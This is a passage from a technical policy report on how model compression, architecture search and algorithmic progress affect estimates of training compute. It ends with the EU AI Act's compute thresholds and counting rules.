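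Kumar and colleagues had proposed a formula for the multiplier, m = 1 − e^(−b/γ), with a fitted constant γ. It agrees well with Frantar and colleagues' results when only the parameters are rounded. With γ = 1.6, it gives 0.92, 0.71 and 0.46 at b = 4, 2 and 1 bits. To account for rounded activations, Kumar and colleagues multiply the parameter term by a similar one for activations, but no single constant in that second term comes close to all four measured values.

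The two groups also disagree about how few bits are worth using in training. Kumar and colleagues' results favored about 8 bits, while Frantar and colleagues found that 4 bits for both parameters and activations may be the best trade-off. *QuEST* (2025), which trained models stably with as little as 1 bit for both, also found the best trade-off at around 4 bits. Better training algorithms probably explain much of the difference. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, show that when rounding errors are small, models trained with QuEST's algorithm reach full efficiency, while those trained with an older one stay below it. The multiplier therefore depends on the training method as well as the model's format.

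Panferov and colleagues also found a way to predict multipliers for new formats. They store random numbers from a bell curve in each format and measure the average squared error. A simple function of that error, fitted once for each type of compression, predicts how well models in the format will learn. When formats are combined, the overall multiplier is the product of the individual ones. Using Frantar and colleagues' figures, a model with 4-bit parameters, half of them zero, would have a multiplier of 0.923 × 0.871, or about 0.80.

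These formulas come from small experiments. Panferov and colleagues' models, for example, had at most 200 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that the multipliers stayed the same when they doubled the training data. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that adding data eventually harms models trained at low precision, and that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits floating-point formats poorly. More recent work still uses the idea. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits an effective count that levels off as bits increase, while *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) begins to develop a theory and describes current understanding as mostly empirical.

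An effective parameter count corrects for how a model stores its weights, but not for what it inherited from its parent model. The D in these formulas is the compressed model's own training data. For Nemotron-51B that would be 45 billion tokens, and no multiplier of 1 or less on its parameter count could explain its performance.

### Puzzle: a search over a trained model's blocks

Choosing where to prune a model is difficult because a change that does little harm in one layer may do much more in another. Bercovich and colleagues made this choice with an architecture search called Puzzle. Unlike the searches described earlier, Puzzle starts from a trained model and looks for more efficient parts that behave almost like the originals.

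Each layer of Llama 70B has an attention sub-block and a feed-forward sub-block. Puzzle allows six options for attention: four with different numbers of key-value heads, which determine how much the model must store about earlier tokens, one that replaces attention with a single matrix multiplication, and one that removes it. It allows nine options for the feed-forward sub-block: the original, versions with 10% to 87% of the channels, a single matrix multiplication, and removal. That gives 54 combinations per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible architectures across the 80 layers.

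Puzzle first builds a library of trained alternatives to the parent model's blocks. Each alternative receives the same input as the parent's block and learns to produce the same output. The loss is the mean squared difference from the parent's output, divided by the mean square of that output, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means no better than outputting zeros. The alternatives don't depend on one another, so they can train in parallel, and about a billion tokens is enough.

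Training the two kinds of sub-block separately makes the library much cheaper. Suppose a developer wants 20 attention variants and 20 feed-forward variants for each of 80 layers:

- Training every pairing as a full block takes 20 × 20 × 80 = 32,000 blocks.
- Training each variant beside the parent's other sub-block, which stays frozen, takes (20 + 20) × 80 = 3,200 sub-blocks.

The search can still combine any attention variant with any feed-forward variant, but the two have never trained together. On a smaller Llama model, Bercovich and colleagues used this lower-compute method to narrow the options, then trained full blocks from those that remained. This raised the average of MMLU and MT-Bench scores (with MT-Bench rescaled to 100 points) from 73.1 to 74.0.

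Next, Puzzle scores every alternative by putting it into an otherwise unchanged parent and measuring the KL divergence from the parent's predictions. It also measures each alternative's running time and memory use on the target processor. An integer program, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices, then minimizes

Σ s(i, j) × x(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the damage from using alternative j in layer i, and x(i, j) is 1 if the design uses it and 0 otherwise. Exactly one alternative per layer must have x = 1, and the total time and memory must stay within set limits. Standard software finds good solutions in seconds because it only has to add up scores. Puzzle sets no limit on the parameter count, which falls only as a side effect of saving time and memory.

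Finally, the assembled child is distilled from the parent as a whole, so that its blocks can adjust to one another's errors. The child already has most of its capability before this step. Nemotron-51B's combined score rose from 82.6 to 85.1 after distillation on 45 billion tokens, compared with 85.5 for the parent. Nemotron-49B recovered 97.8% of its parent's performance on MMLU and MT-Bench after 0.72 billion tokens.

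Nemotron-51B produces 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per second on each processor as its parent, depending on the length of the input and output. Bercovich and colleagues emphasize the 2.17 figure, which is the best case. On a consumer graphics card, a compressed version of Llama 8B runs about as fast as Meta's 3-billion-parameter model, but its combined score is higher, at 74.0 compared with 70.4.

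Compression mostly preserves capability and rarely adds any. It reduces the parameter count modestly. Nemotron-51B has about 1.4 times fewer parameters than its parent, and the smaller Nemotron-H has 1.2 times fewer. The saving in training compute looks very large, but it disappears once the parent's training is included.

### When block scores fail to add up

Puzzle's integer program assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage each replacement causes alone. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (Xu and Yu, 2026) tested this assumption on three image classifiers and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. It compared an additive search with one that also uses measurements of how pairs of replacements interact.

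The assumption can fail even when the blocks don't affect each other, because a small shift δ in a model's output causes damage of roughly kδ², for some constant k. Two replacements that each shift the output by δ in the same direction cause damage of about k(2δ)² = 4kδ², twice the sum of their separate scores. If they shift it by δ in opposite directions, the changes cancel out. Blocks can also affect each other directly, since a damaged layer passes unfamiliar inputs to the next.

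The error grows with how much the search changes. The table shows the accuracy of compressed versions of DeiT-B, a 12-layer image classifier, after Xu and Yu fine-tuned them. The original model scored 82.0%.

| Allowed share of the original running time | Additive search | Search with pair measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 66.1% | 74.5% |
| 40% | 49.2% | 63.8% |

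A major cause was that the additive search removed several neighboring layers. A network can often work without one layer, but the scores don't measure the much greater harm of removing the next one as well. Xu and Yu therefore added a rule allowing at most two removals in any three adjacent layers. At the 40% limit, this raised the additive search's accuracy on DeiT-B from 49.2% to 63.0% without any new measurements. The rule may also have changed which kinds of block the search removed, so adjacency might not explain the whole improvement.

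More fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between the two searches on some networks but not others. On Swin-T, an image classifier that spends much of its running time on attention in its early layers, the gap shrank to less than 2 points within 500 steps. On DeiT-B and its smaller relative DeiT-S, a gap of 3 to 10 points remained at the tightest limits after 10,000 steps.

The language model followed a similar pattern. At 90% of the original running time, the two searches produced models with almost the same perplexity, 18.8 and 18.7, compared with 16.9 for the original. At 60%, the additive search's model had a perplexity of 60.9, and the other search's model had 32.5. The additive search had removed attention from nine adjacent layers.

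It isn't clear how much this affects Puzzle at its usual scale. Nemotron-51B runs about twice as fast as its parent, a speedup at which the additive search did badly on DeiT, but it lost little accuracy. Larger models may contain more redundancy, Puzzle had more ways to shrink a block without removing it, and part of its speedup comes from using fewer processors per copy of the model. Xu and Yu tested no language model above half a billion parameters. Their results give reason to expect trouble with deeper cuts and to measure complete designs before choosing one.

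### Replacing attention after training

Puzzle can delete or simplify attention. Other searches replace it with linear attention and recurrent layers, which developers also use when training from scratch. *Super Apriel* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues' *Mamba-in-the-Llama* (2024) with showing that a trained model's attention parameters are a good starting point for these layers, which made conversion possible with an academic research group's compute.

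Jet-Nemotron (Gu et al., 2025) introduced post-training architecture search (PostNAS), a procedure for choosing which layers to convert in a trained full-attention model. PostNAS freezes the feed-forward blocks so that the search does not have to learn them again. It then uses beam search to decide where to use full attention, sliding-window attention or linear attention, including a new linear design called JetBlock. Beam search keeps a few promising partial designs at each stage and extends only those. This takes little compute, but it can discard a partial design that would have turned out best.

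*Super Apriel* adds Gated DeltaNet and KDA, a related form of linear attention, to the choices. Every layer holds all the alternatives, which are trained at the same time by distillation from a frozen teacher, so the developer can later choose a faster or slower design from the same stored model. The team fits a formula that predicts quality from the choices in all the layers, then finds the formula's exact optimum among designs within the resource limit. The formula is a cluster expansion, which can include terms for groups of layers as well as single layers, so it could capture some of the interactions that additive scores miss. The quality of the chosen design still depends on how well the formula fits.

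These conversions barely affect the parameter count, but they can greatly reduce the operations needed to process long texts. Keeping full attention in a few layers makes that reduction smaller, but it probably avoids the poor recall that Bae and colleagues found in pure Mamba models.

### Which capabilities survive

Nemotron-51B's average of 98.4% covers 11 tests, and the losses on them are uneven.

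| Test | Parent | Nemotron-51B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 8.93 | 8.99 | 100.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.0 | 91.4 | 99.3% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 81.7 | 80.2 | 98.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 75.9 | 73.8 | 97.4% |
| Summarizing news (XLSum) | 33.9 | 31.6 | 93.4% |

The share of the parent's score that the child kept also makes some losses look smaller than they are. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the child kept 97.4% of the parent's points above that. It also made 8% more mistakes than its parent, which may matter more to someone who relies on the answers. These losses are still small, and people who compared the two models' answers blind rated them about equally. But Bercovich and colleagues based the average on common English tests, so a larger loss in another language or in rarely needed knowledge would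 not lower it.

The compressed models perform worse on long texts. Nemotron-51B was trained only on passages of up to 8,000 tokens, and its performance fell beyond 64,000. After Bercovich and colleagues gave Nemotron-49B extra training on long passages, it matched its parent up to 16,000 tokens. It kept 98% of its parent's score at 64,000 tokens but only 95% at 128,000, where the parent already performed poorly.

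The abilities a model keeps after compression depend partly on the text used to compress it. When Bercovich and colleagues built a version using only books from Project Gutenberg, mostly literature, it scored 74.8 on MMLU before final distillation, compared with 78.4 for a version built with varied text. On science and mathematics questions, the scores were 64.5 and 70.4. The version built with books kept much of its technical knowledge even though no technical text was used in compression, but it lost more in technical subjects than in others.

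Xu and Yu's image experiments suggest that such losses can be much larger under heavy compression. In some of them, they fine-tuned compressed classifiers on only 100 of the 1,000 kinds of object the originals could recognize. At 55% of the original running time, the additive version of DeiT-S was 3.6 points behind the pair-aware one on those 100 kinds and 24.6 points behind on all 1,000. Testing only the 100 kinds used in fine-tuning would have missed most of the difference.

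Benchmarks can also hide damage when a model scores close to chance. At 60% of its running time, the additive version of Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 84% of the original's average accuracy on five tests (45.4% compared with 54.2%), but its perplexity was 3.6 times as high. Xu and Yu consider perplexity the more sensitive measure here because the original model was barely above chance on some of the tests.

Further training can restore a skill or even raise it above the parent's level. Nemotron-49B scored 65.8 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 71.7 for its parent. After a short round of training on human preferences and instructions, with 25 million tokens, it scored 82.1, while its MMLU score hardly changed. A small amount of compute can therefore improve one capability substantially with little effect on another. The parent did not get the same extra training, so this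 isn't evidence that the smaller design is better.

A developer can choose which capabilities to protect. Bercovich and colleagues built two models from the same library of blocks, choosing the blocks by KL divergence for one and by accuracy on half of the MMLU subjects for the other. The models ran at almost the same speed. The model built using MMLU accuracy scored higher on the other half of the subjects (66.2% versus 64.9%) but lower on MT-Bench (7.57 versus 8.06).

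## How large architectural gains are and whether they grow with compute

Replacing one operator in a language model has mostly improved it less than doubling its training compute would. Estimates that cover every improvement to training since the early 2010s are thousands of times larger. In the best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), better training methods between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as multiplying compute by 22,000 would have. How much this matters to anyone who relies on compute counts depends on whether the gain is the same at every scale.

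### Where the 22,000-fold estimate comes from

Ho and colleagues did not retrain old models with new methods. They gathered results for about 231 language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, which researchers have long used as test sets, and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula that includes the date:

L = A / (P × e^(gt))^a + B / (D × e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" data. Compute is about 6PD, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2^(120/8.4), or about 20,000, over ten years.

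The 22,000 figure is therefore extrapolated from a trend. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data, and they warn against concluding that anyone could now match a very large old model with a tiny new one. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to growth in the compute developers actually used, which rose about a millionfold over the same years, and a smaller part to algorithms.

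The formula assumes that a later date helps every developer equally at every scale. Versions in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well, so the data are consistent with either a steady stream of inventions or a few whose benefits grow with compute. Developers also adopted new methods while building bigger models, which makes the effects of method and scale hard to separate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes Parker Whitfill's objection that some developers have better methods than others at any given time, and that ignoring this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

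### Ablations account for less than a factor of ten

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. In these experiments, called ablations, they swapped one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
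|---|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each block | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

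The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual estimates, including one for the step from the LSTM to an early transformer, and got a 21.7-fold gain. When they compared the LSTM directly with the modern transformer, the gain was 7.9-fold. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern model than in its original setting, so removing modern components one at a time would exaggerate the value of each.

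Nearly all of the shortfall comes from changes made after 2017. Four changes distinguish a modern transformer from an early one. Multiplying their individual gains gives 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. Dividing the total product by 3.55, or the total measured gain by 1.33, leaves a factor of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to the early transformer. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues estimated the combined gains from fitted scaling curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the four changes, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the whole change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, but the product of the individual gains is too high in either case.

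Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies: a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, at most 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with model size. Gundlach and colleagues fitted different exponents for the LSTM and the transformer, which implies a gain of this kind. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

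The second comparison seems to involve some extrapolation. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations, estimated as 6PD, and the fitted curve doesn't reach 2.5 until nearly 10¹⁸. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 77 at 2017 compute levels. Ho and colleagues' estimate from published results was only 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

The other gain that depends on scale comes from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues assume the Chinchilla formula is correct and calculate how much compute a developer would have wasted by following Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice. Their equation gives a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ operations, 1.0 at 10¹⁹ and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². At 10²⁵ it gives about 46, because the old advice would lead to a model with 6 trillion parameters trained on only 260 billion tokens. It isn't clear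 how many developers followed that advice, so the historical gain may be smaller than calculated.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all of this to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
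| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on compute make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for dividing up a total whose parts multiply. The remaining factor of 2.6 is the product of the measured 1.33 for the post-2017 changes and the assumed 2 for mixtures of experts. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could be due to data, tokenizers, untested inventions or errors in their exponents.

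### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

All of these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM curve is extrapolated about 100,000-fold beyond the largest LSTM run, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction, keeping the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so the agreement with Ho and colleagues is weak evidence that the decomposition is right. Epoch AI quotes a yearly gain of 2.23 from an earlier revision of the paper. The current revision gives 2.1, and that difference alone halves the total over eleven years.

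The statistical fit is tight, and the choice of irreducible loss makes little difference. Tuning is a bigger worry, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues also used passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage, since transformers tend to make better use of long texts.

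The two changes accounted for more than half of the logarithmic gain in all of these tests, so the claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is more robust than the figure of 3,360, but it describes only past progress. In the large comparisons of newer operators by Beck and colleagues and by Merrill and colleagues, no operator had a clearly steeper scaling curve than the transformer. The move from the LSTM to the transformer may be the only time a new architecture has clearly changed the scaling exponent for language.

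### How the choice of reference changes the rate

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. If developers train mixture-of-experts transformers and invent nothing further, but raise their compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year. The same models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is 0%.

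The 63% comes from two curves that diverge as compute increases. With the fitted exponents, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by roughly 50% each time the LSTM's compute increases 4.1-fold, and by roughly 75% each time the transformer's compute does. The published 63% lies between these two rates.

A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% would be predicting progress relative to a method that hardly anyone still uses. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier on compute, and its documentation lists ignoring scale as a limitation.

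### Gains that need large compute and gains that don't

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already sorted innovations by whether they need scale. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help a lot at high compute but help little or do harm at low compute. They classed the transformer and mixtures of experts as compute-dependent and, from published results, estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent, with estimated gains of about 1.7 each.

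The 11-fold estimate for mixtures of experts is doubtful because it compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million. As Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, the two models differ in much more than their experts. The sevenfold estimate comes from a comparison with equal operations per token. After reading several other studies, Gundlach and colleagues settled on a gain of at most twofold.

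Sanderson and colleagues tested some of their classifications in small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps.

| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which stores less about each token | 0.67 | 0.93 |
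| Sparse attention, which skips many earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two kinds of attention harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one, as the theory predicts. However, the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined gain nearly halved when the model doubled in size. The runs were also much shorter than the 600,000 steps a full-size model of this kind needs, so a change that only speeds up early learning would look better than it is.

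The figures for sparse attention are also inconsistent. The larger model's lowest loss was 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without it. Under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, any change that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, so the reported gain of 0.96 must be a mistake. The corrected figure would support their theory more strongly, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

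### Faster estimates from recent models

Estimates from newer models are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and another group of colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single capability score and modeled it as

score = k × log(compute) + b

where b represents the quality of a model's software, meaning its algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models whose developers had changed little except the compute, then calculated how fast b rose. The result was a sixfold fall each year in the compute needed for a given score, with a range from 2 to 50.

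The range is so wide because the answer depends on k. If scores rise by 10 points a year at fixed compute, and ten times the compute also adds 10 points, efficiency improves tenfold a year. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, the same yearly rise represents a 3.2-fold improvement. The main estimate of k came from just 12 Llama models.

Aaron Scher used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, found the first model to reach it and then each later model that did so with less compute than any before. A line through these points shows how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average of the lines for 2023 to 2025 is a fall by a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60, and the median is a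 factor of 16.

The higher figure, a weighted average of 57, depends heavily on one score and would drop to about 25 without it. At that score, 45 points, the line falls 30,000-fold a year, partly because it starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. After a reader objected to the influence of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Scher removed both models and got 44 and 16. His overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

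Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. They can do this partly by training on the outputs of the model that had it first. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing how well an old method would have done with today's compute. Scher expects the two rates to differ and doesn't estimate the frontier rate.

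### Architecture or data

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain rates like these. His best guess for all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, is about a tenfold efficiency gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't differ enough to make this plausible. He thinks better data probably explains much of the gap, an argument he credits to Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

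Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation also counts as progress in these estimates because they exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Millidge sees signs that architecture and optimizers are starting to matter more again, such as DeepSeek's compressed form of attention and a new optimizer called Muon.

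Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took seven published recipes for building and training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data gained a factor of 12.0 over the oldest data, and the newest recipe gained a factor of 3.7 over the oldest recipe.

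Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their efficiency figures suggest otherwise. If the gains were independent, moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 should have raised efficiency about 44-fold. They measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is about a third of the expected gain, a shortfall similar to the one in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

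The choice of benchmark probably inflates the gains from data. The tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and the newest data collection uses a filter trained to pick text that improves model performance. The Pile, which contains a lot of computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the 2019 data, perhaps because the benchmarks barely test those subjects. Small models also benefit more from careful filtering. Patel and Han suspect that large models can learn from lower-quality text too, and would do worse if strict filtering meant training on the same text dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that used 10 to 1,000 times as much compute, in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another.

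Gundlach and colleagues and Patel and Han study different changes, which may explain why the first study seems to credit architecture with most of the progress and the second seems to credit data. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM. For the recipe changes since then, both studies find modest gains: 3.7 in one and 1.33 to 2.7 in the other. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't have found a large gain from data, because they trained every model on the same text.

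Patel and Han add that the efficiency of small models is an unfair test of architectural work, because much of that work kept large training runs from failing and has little value at small scale, where runs rarely fail.

### Why the estimates differ

| Comparison | Yearly fall in compute for equal performance |
|---|---|
| Open recipes and data collections in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| LSTMs and transformers on the same text, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
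| Published perplexity results, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Combined benchmark score, with the value of compute taken from model families | 6-fold |
| Cheapest model to reach each benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The lowest estimates come from controlled experiments on small models, which leave out most benefits of scale and everything developers do after pretraining. The estimates from published models include improvements in data, even if the researchers didn't intend to include them. Ho and colleagues say they can't separate better data from better use of data.

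The two highest estimates rely on benchmark scores, which include gains from later training. Scher also scores each reasoning model at its highest effort setting, so part of the apparent saving in training compute comes from extra compute used on every answer. Developers may also have trained recent models with these benchmarks in mind. Selecting the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each score adds another bias, because it favors models whose compute has been underestimated.

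Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates, each a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year, match by coincidence. Two measure the fall in compute needed for training, and the third measures the fall in the cost of running a model, which comes mainly from distillation.

Which estimate to use when judging capability from compute depends on the question. Scher's estimate is the most relevant to how soon a smaller developer could reproduce a known capability. The ablations are a better guide to how much capability a compute count might miss because of a new design alone, and they suggest a gain of a few times for the changes made since 2017.

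### When capability rose and compute fell

In some pairs of models, the newer one is more capable even though it took less compute to train. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that came out seven and a half months later. The newer model took about a tenth as much compute to train and scored higher on benchmarks when it reasoned before answering. Without the reasoning and other later training, the two were very close, so the newer model's lead came from what was added after pretraining. It also costs more to use, because it writes many more tokens per answer.

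Ho cites GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. It performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month's progress, efficiency would be growing 244-million-fold per year, so most of the difference must come from differences between the companies. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency among models released around the same time, even by the same developer.

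A comparison with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier model, would avoid that problem, but OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. One reader of Scher's analysis puts GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ operations and speculates that OpenAI needed it to make GPT-5. If so, GPT-5's training compute would leave out some of the compute that produced its capability, just as a distilled model's training compute leaves out its teacher's.

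The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, covers a longer period. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU. Ho calculates that this is a gain of a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

### Small and large developers

If architectural gains grow with compute, small developers benefit less from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer training with 10¹⁶ operations gained only about 20-fold from all the algorithmic changes they considered. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance every two years, would have given a 32-fold gain in a decade. They write that frontier developers gained by a factor of tens of thousands, but their own central estimate is much lower, at 3,360.

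Large developers are also better placed to discover such gains. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI article by one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An automated search that tests small models would probably miss these advances. Sparse attention roughly halved efficiency at 50 million parameters, so a search like ASI-ARCH, which first tests designs at 20 million, would have discarded it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

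Better data may help small developers more. They can filter text carefully without running short of it, and distill models that larger companies have paid to train. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find such improvements by training on different data and comparing the results. Searching over data might therefore improve small models more than searching over architectures.

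Limits on compute would restrict some kinds of progress more than others. Gundlach and colleagues expect such limits to slow algorithmic progress substantially if most gains depend on scale, while Sanderson and colleagues emphasize the gains that would continue without more hardware. Catch-up would also continue, and Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that regulators would have to lower compute thresholds as this happened.

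## What compute rules count, what they leave out and where thresholds should stand

Barnett expects that regulators will have to lower thresholds, but this only helps if their counts include the compute that made a model capable. Under the European Union's detailed rules on what to count, two models built from the same parent with the same amount of new training can have counts that differ by a factor of 14.

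### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

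A recital in the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, as general-purpose. The Commission set its compute threshold at 10²³ FLOP because models of about that size typically take that much compute to train. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission's draft had used 10²². Even the higher threshold covers at least 201 models, and possibly another 126, according to an Epoch AI count cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

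The Commission's examples show how poorly parameter count matches training compute. Model C is above the compute threshold, while Model A, which has more than six times as many parameters, is below it. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so an exceptionally versatile model can still be general-purpose below 10²³ FLOP, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even above it.

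Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above this threshold, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence, which can include benchmark results, forecasts and details such as the architecture and number of parameters. Safeguards don't count as evidence, because the Commission considers a capable model risky even if its provider has taken precautions.

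The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include parameter count, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and number of users. The law can therefore cover a small model whose better architecture makes it as capable as the largest ones. However, under the current rules providers have to notify the Commission only on the basis of compute, so it would have to identify any other model without being notified by the provider.

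### What the Commission counts

The counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, has applied since 27 July 2026. The firm also dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, a year later than the Commission does. This is probably a typo, but anyone applying the rules should check for a newer edition.

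For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Providers can estimate compute from either 6PD or chip-hours, and their best estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

Cumulative compute includes the forward passes that generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. This can be far more than the training itself. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion and trains a 25-billion-parameter model on them:

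- Writing the text takes 2 × 400 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training on the selected text takes 6 × 25 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

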